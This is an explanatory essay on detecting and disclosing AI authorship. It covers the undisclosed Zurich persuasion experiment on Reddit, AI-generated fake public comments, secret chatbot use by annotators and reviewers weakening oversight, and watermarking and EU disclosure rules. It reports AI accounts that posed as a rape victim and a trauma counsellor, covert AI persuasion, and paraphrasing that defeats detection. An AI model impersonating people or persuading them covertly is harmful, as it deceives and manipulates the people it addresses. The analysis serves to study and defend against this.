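| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 6.2 |
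| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 6.7 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 3.3 |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2–3% | 1 |

Personal details seem to have added little, since the generic and personalised results are well within each other's margin of error. The model trained on successful comments did worst.

The human rate covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who put in little effort, while each AI comment was the best of 16. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing their accounts with experienced users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The generic condition had a higher success rate than about 96% of those users.

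Deleted posts are a bigger problem. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped the 583 (55%) that were later deleted. If people who lost interest in the debate were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining 478 came from people who were easier to persuade. The draft doesn't make clear whether the human rate also leaves out deleted posts.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI comments earned around 70 deltas on the 478 posts. If they had earned none on the other 583, their overall rate would be 6.6%, about 2.4 times the human rate. The final count of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments gives 7.7%, 2.8 times the human rate. The AI accounts probably did better than the average commenter, but their advantage may be smaller than the draft suggests.

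A delta also shows only that a poster found an argument convincing at the time. Nobody asked the posters weeks later what they believed. And because none of the accounts were disclosed as AI, the experiment can't show whether hiding the AI's involvement made the arguments more persuasive.

### The ethical objections

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told its moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists AI accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

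The moderators also objected to the profiling of users. They said the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics committee, which had approved arguments based on values. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the model's profiling prompt falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

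The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the importance of the question justified doing so. People who know they are in a study may respond differently, and real manipulators would not ask for consent. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. That method avoids deception, but it can't show how an unsuspecting person would respond in a live debate.

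Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes both.

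The ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After Reddit announced that it would make legal demands, the university said the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. Outsiders can therefore judge the success rates only from a short draft.

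### Did anybody notice?

The draft states that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody asked the users to look for AI, and anyone who suspected a comment was AI-generated might have ignored it.

The selection process may also have removed the most obviously artificial replies. The researchers read every comment to screen for harm, not for signs of AI, but they could also have rejected one that began with a chatbot's introductory remarks.

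The forum's rules probably discouraged public accusations too. The moderators assured members that Rule 3 "does not prevent you from discussing fake AI accounts" from the experiment, which suggests that the rule normally restricted such comments. Suspicious users could still have contacted the moderators privately, and the moderators didn't report in their announcement how many did. But they learned of the experiment from the researchers, so no private report seems to have exposed it.

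Such a rule makes sense because false accusations could far outnumber correct ones. The AI accounts together posted about 10 to 15 comments a day, out of roughly 7,000 on the whole forum. The weak judge in the first section catches 60% of AI texts and wrongly flags 40% of human ones. If users were equally accurate and 15 comments a day were AI-written, they would make 9 correct accusations a day and about 2,800 false ones.

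Reddit's own systems "shadow-banned" 21 of the researchers' 34 initial accounts within two weeks, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. A shadow-banned account can still read and post, but other users can't see what it writes. The other 13 accounts stayed active for months. The claim that nobody noticed is therefore wrong if it includes the platform, although Reddit's chief legal officer said that the company hadn't known about the experiment.

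### What an account reveals that a text does not

Reddit has not published its reasons for restricting the 21 accounts. Platforms can generally see how old an account is, how often it posts, which network it connects from and which other accounts behave the same way. Forum members can see only part of this information, and a detector given only one comment has none of it. Paraphrasing a comment does not change these records.

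An account's behaviour is evidence about who controls it, but not about who wrote its posts. Twenty paid workers posting from one office may look like a bot network even if they write everything themselves, and a retired teacher who has a chatbot write all her comments may look like any other member.

Someone who collects the comments can learn more even from their wording. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the Zurich comments, from 33 accounts. In 43%, the account claimed a personal identity or experience, such as being a veteran or a lawyer. About 75% cited outside sources, and 93% disagreed with or corrected the poster. In earlier studies of human arguments on the forum, most comments made no claim to authority.

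Half of the AI comments were between 200 and 256 words long. A single 226-word comment would not stand out, but hundreds of similar length from a small group of accounts might have. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human ones from the same discussions, so some of the differences could come from the topics or from how the studies labelled them.

Platforms also look for accounts that act together. Suppose a forum has 1,000 discussions in a week and two accounts each join 20 of them at random. They would share 0.4 discussions on average, and the chance of sharing five or more is about 1 in 40,000. For a pair already under suspicion, an overlap of five would be strong evidence of coordination. But 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs, so about 12 pairs would overlap that much by chance. Friends and people with the same hobby would also overlap far more than random users, so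 a platform needs several kinds of evidence before it bans anyone.

### Persuasion by a hidden machine

The Zurich experiment mainly concerns the harm of a machine changing someone's mind while posing as a person. Two other harms are false consensus, where many voices falsely appear to be independent, and distrust of genuine people. The experiment barely tested false consensus, because the comments that Jaidka and Ahmed studied were spread over 1,515 discussions, about one per discussion.

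A hidden persuader's influence depends on whether people want to discuss the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot. For some, it argued against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

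Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which could have been due to chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

The covert chatbot's main obstacle was getting a chance to bring up basic income. Although the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to encourage the subject, 40% of the people assigned to the chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. On r/changemyview, by contrast, every poster had asked for counterarguments, so the Zurich accounts never had to create an opening. Their success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well bots could persuade people who are discussing something unrelated, such as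 football.

All participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the covert version hid only its aim. The open version still changed many answers, at least when researchers asked immediately afterwards. Telling people that an argument comes from AI may therefore remove little of its effect.

It should do more against invented experience, because readers who know that a model wrote "I'm a survivor" have no reason to treat it as testimony. Text detection could also reduce this part of the harm, but AI comments were so rare on the forum that most of a detector's flags would be wrong unless its false positive rate were well below 0.5%.

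A persuader can also choose text that is hard to detect as model-generated. The community-aligned model was trained on real forum comments, and the detector Pangram failed to flag nearly all of the literary imitations that Chakrabarty and colleagues produced with similar training. If a detector missed the persuader's comments too, the forum would have to rely on the account's behaviour.

### A false appearance of many voices

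Officials often judge how many people care about an issue by the number of letters they receive. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its plans for internet regulation. One organised campaign produced more than 8 million, and a student on the other side submitted 7 million with a script. The fraud was easy to spot because only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38% of the total.

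Language models remove that clue by writing a different letter each time. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether such letters would get replies, and describe the results in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020, students wrote letters to politicians on six issues, including gun control and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators.

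Legislators replied to the AI emails only about 2 percentage points less often than to the human ones. On gun control and health the response rates were almost identical, and on education the AI emails did slightly better, though that difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the AI emails got replies about 4 points less often.

A reply doesn't prove that a legislator believed a person had written the email, since some offices may answer nearly everything. Some legislators noticed mistakes in the AI emails, one of which began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father". Newer models rarely make such errors, so the results probably understate how convincing AI letters can be now.

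The senders would have been fictitious even if students had written every word. A resident who asks a chatbot to put her complaint into good English is still one real person expressing her own view. A text detector would flag her letter and miss a human-written letter sent under a stolen name.

A dispute in southern California shows why the difference matters. In June 2025, the region's air quality board voted 7–5 against rules that favoured electric heating over gas. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most items attract fewer than ten. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaign platform.

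The headline of GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* makes a stronger claim than the text, which says that AI's role is unclear. CiviClick's chief executive denies that the company used AI in this campaign. The emails' effect is also uncertain, since a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge such rules in court and many people spoke against them at the meeting.

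The better evidence is about who sent the comments. The agency's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed their letters, and three knew nothing about them. Takemura adds in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages under different names came from one CiviClick email address. One email thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule that his agency had written.

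Five replies are far too few to estimate how many letters were fake. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The agency could learn more by calling a few hundred randomly chosen senders. It is also considering a secure website for comments.

Officials elsewhere face similar problems:

- In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the people named had not sent them, Takemura reports.
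- In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people told regulators that they had never sent the comments submitted in their names. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that regulators there have since recommended delaying rules that would phase out gas water heaters.
- In Ohio, some people want a crackdown on seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

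On social media, one operator can run many accounts that agree with each other. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes among simple botnets, sets of invented characters that people direct, and AI "swarms", whose members share information and adapt with some independence. The Zurich accounts were closer to invented characters because a researcher approved every comment.

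Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like common sense. People often judge an idea by how many others seem to have reached it separately. If any two opinions in a group of *n* have a correlation of *r*, their average carries as much information as this many independent opinions:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

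A hundred opinions with a pairwise correlation of 0.2 carry about as much information as five independent ones. If one operator dictates all hundred, the correlation is 1 and they carry no more information than a single opinion.

This danger is still mostly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite a study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or voting. But that campaign relied on people, and AI makes it much cheaper to run many accounts and adapt their messages.

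Text detection can help a platform find a swarm that uses unaltered chatbot prose, but it can't show that fifty accounts belong to one operator. The researchers therefore recommend looking for unlikely coordination and strengthening proof of identity. Coordination is hard to interpret because genuine protesters also post in bursts. Identity checks can exclude people without documents and endanger dissidents, so the researchers suggest letting people verify themselves but post anonymously. Someone could still rent or steal verified accounts.

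### Distrust of genuine people

People who know that hidden bots exist may start to doubt that real commenters are human. One commenter on Retraction Watch's article about the Zurich experiment claimed, without evidence, that Reddit was 95% bots. Another wrote that they would stop letting anything they read online change their mind if AI comments became common.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* measured such suspicion in 863 reviews of three stars or fewer, covering 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and 38 reviews (4.4%) passed the threshold for suspicion. The share was 35% (13 of 37) among reviews of books about generative AI, compared with 5.7% (8 of 141) among reviews of gardening books.

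The sample favoured negative reviews that other customers had found helpful, so these are shares of prominent complaints rather than of all readers. The true share for books on generative AI is also uncertain and could be from about a fifth to a half.

The study separates two kinds of accusation. In the first, reviewers use "AI-generated" mostly as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing, and those who suspected AI did complain more about thin content. In the second, several reviewers of the same book point to specific evidence, such as an author who doesn't seem to exist or chatbot answers left in the text. Outside the technical categories, 4 of 9 accusations cited such evidence, compared with 3 of 20 for books about AI.

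Readers of books about AI may suspect AI writing more readily because the subject is on their minds, or those books may contain more AI text. The study did not establish who wrote the books. Agreement between reviewers is also weaker evidence than it seems because Amazon shows customers earlier reviews, so one accusation can prompt another. Average ratings can hide the suspicion. The book that drew the most accusations still had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI.

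A detector with very few false positives would be more reliable than a reader's hunch, so it could spare some authors false accusations of using AI. But a suspicious reader who knows that detectors miss disguised text may not believe a "human" verdict, and a single false positive could make things worse for the author. An accusation that an author doesn't exist is easier to settle, because Amazon can ask the publisher for proof. It has no comparable proof to ask for when a reader says that a gardening book sounds like ChatGPT.

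## Oversight that depends on knowing who wrote something

A reader who wrongly takes a gardening book for ChatGPT's work does limited harm. Mistakes about authorship can cost more when people supervise AI systems, because the supervision often assumes that a person has added something the system could not. This happens in at least three settings:

- **Training:** developers ask people to compare or criticise a model's answers, then train the model on the responses.
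- **Approval:** a model recommends a decision, such as refusing a loan, and an official approves it with written reasons. The reasons should show that a person examined the case.
- **Second opinions:** an organisation asks someone to check a model's result because a person is unlikely to make all the same mistakes.

If a model secretly supplies the ratings, the reasons or the second opinion, the organisation has less human checking than it believes.

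### Feedback from people who use models

Developers usually train models on people's judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid annotators rank a model's answers (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher.

The early evidence that paid workers were passing tasks to chatbots comes from written summaries rather than ratings. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). GPTZero had caught only six of ten ChatGPT summaries, so they trained a detector for this task. It labelled 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as AI-written at an ordinary cutoff and 15 (33%) at a strict one.

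Keystroke records supported the result. The detector flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, and all 15 summaries it flagged at the strict cutoff involved pasting. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with 168 people on another platform, Prolific, and again estimated that about a third used a model. In a group of 720, asking people directly not to use a model and showing the abstract as an image they couldn't copy lowered the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%.

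The summaries labelled AI-written were more alike than the others, but they included more of the abstracts' essential keywords (40% against 31%). An employer who checked only quality would therefore have favoured the people who used chatbots.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in 2025. About 9% submitted answers that they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter cheating, and these participants outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. The lower figure doesn't show that the practice has declined, because the tasks differed and a keystroke check misses anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer.

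*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using models, most often from the writing style or from suspiciously fast work. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which the instructions did not forbid.

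The problem also affects companies that train leading models. Cox (2026) spoke to contractors working on OpenAI's models for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One shared what appeared to be their own termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work.

An internal document told reviewers of contractors' work not to use GPTZero or any other detector, because such tools "are not reliable". It also told them not to explain their suspicions, since contractors could then hide the signs of AI use. A few anonymous interviews can't show how common this is.

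Ratings are harder to check than summaries because a click contains no prose for a detector or a practised annotator to examine. Secret model use could also do more damage than carelessness, because random errors tend to cancel out while a model's preferences all shift the result in the same direction. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If a fifth of the ratings come from people who click at random, A still wins with 58%. If that fifth comes from a model that always prefers B, A gets only 48% and loses.

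Some contamination may be tolerable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models, and the reward signal halved only when a sixth to a third of the labels were corrupt. But the models' scores on the standard accuracy test barely changed, so a developer who relied on that test could miss serious contamination.

A rating can be bad even if a person provably gave it. One contractor told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. When Wu secretly swapped people's choices for the opposite ones in an experiment, they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the least consistent annotators from a dataset changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

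A model's ratings aren't always bad, either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) openly combines human and model labels, giving each model the annotators' guidelines and up to eight labelled examples. A developer who knows which labels came from a model can test them against human ones and decide how far to trust them, but can't do so if the model was used secretly.

### The cost of lost independence

In an invented example, a benefits office uses a model to decide 10,000 claims, and a person reviews every decision. The model gets 5% of the claims wrong, and human reviewers miss 30% of its errors. That lets through 150 wrong decisions, or 1.5% of all claims. Now suppose that a fifth of the reviews secretly come from a model that misses 90% of the errors:

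| Who really did the review | Errors in those claims | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 400 | 120 |
| A model | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 500 | 210 |

The share of claims with an uncaught error rises to 2.1%. In general, with an error rate *e*, a share *s* of secret model reviews, and miss rates *h* for people and *m* for the model:

uncaught errors = *e* × [(1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *m*]

Here the rate of uncaught errors is 0.05 × (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.021. This is a 40% increase, but the office still believes that a person checks every claim.

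The 90% miss rate is plausible if the reviewers' chatbot is the same model that decided the claims, or a close relative, because it may repeat the reasoning that caused the error. A different model might miss far fewer errors. If it missed only 10%, the secret reviews would lower the share of uncaught errors to 1.3%. The value of a single review therefore depends on how often the model misses errors compared with a person.

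Independence matters more when the office pays for two reviews of each claim. If people's mistakes are unrelated, two human reviewers will both miss 9% of the errors, and 0.45% of claims will slip through. Suppose instead that each review has a one-in-five chance of secretly coming from the model that misses 90%. If two reviews by that model always miss the same errors, the result is:

0.05 × (0.64 × 0.09 + 0.32 × 0.27 + 0.04 × 0.9) = 0.009

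The three terms cover two human reviews, one human and one model review, and two model reviews. With two reviews, the uncaught share doubles from 0.45% to 0.9%, compared with a rise of only 40% with one review.

Even a good model can be a poor source of second opinions. A model that misses 10% of errors is three times as careful as a person who misses 30%. But if both reviewers secretly consult it, together they still miss 10%, whereas two independent people would miss 9%. (Real people's mistakes overlap too, so the true figure for two people would be somewhat higher.)

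The office can check for this problem without finding out who wrote anything. If it plants 100 known errors among the claims, it should expect human reviewers to miss about 30 and the mixed group to miss about 42. Human reviewers with a 30% miss rate would have less than a 1% chance of missing 42 or more.

Written reasons are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can argue for whichever decision it is given. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was prompted to argue both for and against the same answers to common-sense questions. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The model argued for "bedroom" because bedrooms are private, and against it because people often share them.

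These arguments affected how plausible people found the answers. On a five-point scale, arguments against a correct answer lowered its average rating by 1.39 points for social questions and 1.08 for general ones. Arguments for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters may explain part of the change.

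A reviewer who reads the model's case before forming a view can therefore lose independence even without copying any of its wording. To avoid this, the office could require reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the model's reasons.

### The same fallacies under different labels

Telling overseers who wrote a text can also affect their judgement. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) studied this with logical fallacies, which readers can spot without knowing anything about the subject. In one comment, the fallacy was that people should stick to the tradition of fearing snakes because it had long saved lives in Nepal.

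The 505 American participants each rated 32 comments on news articles, and half of the comments contained a fallacy. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either the same label on every comment or no labels. Regardless of the label, people had written all the comments with AI assistance. The table shows the average logic rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the comments with fallacies. A lower score means readers were better at noticing the flaw.

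| Stated author | Rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments scored about 3.8 on average, whatever the label. Readers scored fallacious comments roughly 1.4 points lower than sound ones when there was no label, but only about 0.5 points lower when they believed that a person had written them. Readers in the two groups with mainly human labels were no less confident, but they finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they checked the logic less carefully.

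The harm came from labels that reassured readers a person was behind the argument. The "AI" label did not make readers noticeably harsher or sharper than no label. Participants understood "human with AI assistance" to mean that a person had the ideas and AI polished them, and "AI with human assistance" to mean the reverse. They seem to have been less careful when they thought the ideas came from a person, regardless of who had worked on the prose.

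The experiment has limits. The comments were short, fallacies were far more common in them than in what people normally read, and no participant saw a mixture of labels. An official reading a long report with real consequences may take more care.

Nahar and colleagues also had three models rate the comments, and the labels had little effect on their ratings. But all three models rated sound and fallacious comments closer together than people who saw no label did, with gaps of 1.24 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. An office that used one as a second reader would also have to check whether it shares the first model's mistakes.

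### Whether overseers should know the source

The experiment is good evidence for judging arguments blind, without knowing who wrote them. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on the author, and readers were less likely to notice that a conclusion didn't follow when the argument was labelled "human". Blind judgement also keeps people who dislike anything by AI from rejecting sound arguments.

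The argument for telling overseers who wrote a text is that readers cannot check some statements from the text alone, such as the invented experiences on Reddit. If a reviewer's report says, "I phoned the landlord, who confirmed the rent," its value depends on whether somebody made the call. Overseers also need to know who wrote each text to count how many independent opinions they have.

Nahar and colleagues chose a task in which the label carried no useful information, and they suggest studying cases in which it does. Their result shows that knowing the source can do harm while someone is assessing the steps of an argument, but not that overseers should never learn it.

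An organisation can get most of the benefits of reviewing reasoning both with and without its source by splitting the work between two people. One person judges the reasoning without being told who or what wrote it, and records a verdict. Someone else then uses the source to decide which statements need checking and how many independent opinions the organisation has.

Readers who aren't told the source will still guess, and earlier experiments found that people's guesses about authorship correlate with their opinion of a text. Withholding the source may also be unpopular, since participants in the label experiment ranked "no disclosure" as their least preferred option. But a reader who guesses wrong can be less certain than one who is given an official label.

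### Ways to establish origin without judging style

**Logs and drafts** show how a text was written. A keystroke log can prove that someone pasted 300 words at once, and a version history can show an argument changing over several days. Neither proves where pasted text came from, and many of the Mechanical Turk workers had pasted parts of the original abstract. A log fails to detect a chatbot's answer if the writer reads it on a phone and types it out. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that blocking copy and paste can make detection harder, because it removes one of the best clues.

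**Signed records** use a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A valid signature proves that the keyholder signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. A trusted time stamp also shows when they signed it. C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin and edits, works this way. The record usually disappears when someone copies the words into an email. A person can also sign a report that a model wrote, so the signature shows who takes responsibility for the report but not who wrote it.

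**Watermarks** leave a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Google's SynthID-Text works roughly like this:

1. At each point in the text, the model draws several candidates for the next word from those it considers likely.
2. A secret key, combined with the preceding words, gives each candidate a score.
3. The candidates compete in a knockout tournament, in which higher scores win, and the model writes the winner.
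4. A detector with the key later recalculates the scores. Watermarked text has unusually high ones.

A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose the key favours half of the possible words at each point. A person who doesn't know the key then uses favoured words about 50% of the time, while the watermarked model uses them 60% of the time. In a 100-word passage, a person would reach 60 favoured words by luck about once in 35 texts. In 400 words, a person would reach 240 only about once in 25,000 texts. If an editor then replaced half the words in the longer passage, the expected number of favoured words would fall to 220, which a person would reach about once in 40 texts.

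A strong watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model produced much of the wording. The lack of one proves very little, because the writer may have used a model without a watermark or had another model paraphrase the text. Watermarks are also weak in factual answers, where the model has few suitable words to choose from.

**Disclosure duties** require people to say whether they used a model. Admissions are usually reliable because people have little reason to make false ones, but denials are much less reliable. In the Prolific experiment, 31 workers showed near-certain signs of using a model, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting leftover text from ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of them admitted it.

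**Live questioning** tests whether the stated author understands the text. An examiner can ask questions the text may not answer, such as which alternatives the author rejected or what fact would change the conclusion. As in a university oral examination, good answers show only that the author understands the text at the time of the interview. On a video call, the author may be reading a model's answers from another screen. Nervous people can also answer badly about work that is entirely their own.

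An official who can explain why a claim should succeed and respond to new objections may understand it well enough to approve it, even if a chatbot raised the main point first. The argument's source does matter for a second opinion, because someone can fully understand a borrowed argument and still share its mistake.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act now requires some of these measures. Under Article 50(2), companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the output, including text, in a form that machines can read and detect. Under Article 50(4), organisations that use the systems must label deepfakes and certain AI-generated text about matters of public interest.

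These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* web page. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. That deadline has just passed, so it is too early to know how well providers are following the rule.

The code, published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary, but the duties in Article 50 are mandatory. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that choose another way must demonstrate that it is adequate. As of 18 November 2026, the Commission listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for organisations that use AI, so 56 had signed both.

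The code recommends combining several methods. According to the law firm PLMJ, these include signed, time-stamped metadata and imperceptible watermarks. Providers can also log what their systems generate, which suits text better than images, but logging alone doesn't satisfy Article 50. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, providers must also offer the public a free way to check for their marks.

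PLMJ reports that the code treats watermark detection in free-form text as one of the less reliable methods and allows only specialists access to it. The benefits office in the example might therefore be unable to run the check itself.

The labelling duty also has a large exception. The European Commission explains that text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A European newspaper could probably publish an opinion piece like Druckenmiller's without a label if its editors had reviewed it properly.

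This exception makes sense if the aim is to ensure that somebody answers for errors, but it assumes that the human review took place. An editor who asked a chatbot to check the article and then approved it unread would be claiming the exemption for a review that no person had done. The rule on labelling AI text therefore itself depends on knowing whether a person or a model did the review.

### Why a record of writing is not a record of thinking

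These methods miss who did the reasoning, as two reviewers at the benefits office show. Farah reads a claimant's file, notices that the model counted the same income twice, and gives her notes to a chatbot to write up. Tom doesn't open the file. He asks the chatbot whether the decision is right and types its reasons in his own words.

| Method | Farah's report | Tom's report |
|---|---|---|
| Keystroke log | Shows a large block of pasted text | Shows ordinary typing |
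| Signed record | Shows that Farah signed it | Shows that Tom signed it |
| Watermark | Probably present, if the chatbot uses one | Probably absent |
| Disclosure | "I used AI" | "I used AI", or a denial because he wrote every word |
| Live questioning | She can explain the double counting | He may do well if he remembers the chatbot's answer |

The log and the watermark would both cast suspicion on Farah, even though she is the one who examined the claim. Rajendhran and colleagues had people write 50 stories from a model's outlines, and a log would also have shown those stories as entirely human writing.

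Questioning comes closest to testing what the office cares about, but Tom could pass if the examiner asks only about the reasons in his report. A question about something else in the file, such as the date on a payslip, would be harder for him. The office could also check which documents each reviewer opened. This would show that Tom never looked at the income statements, but it wouldn't detect a reviewer who opened every page without reading it.
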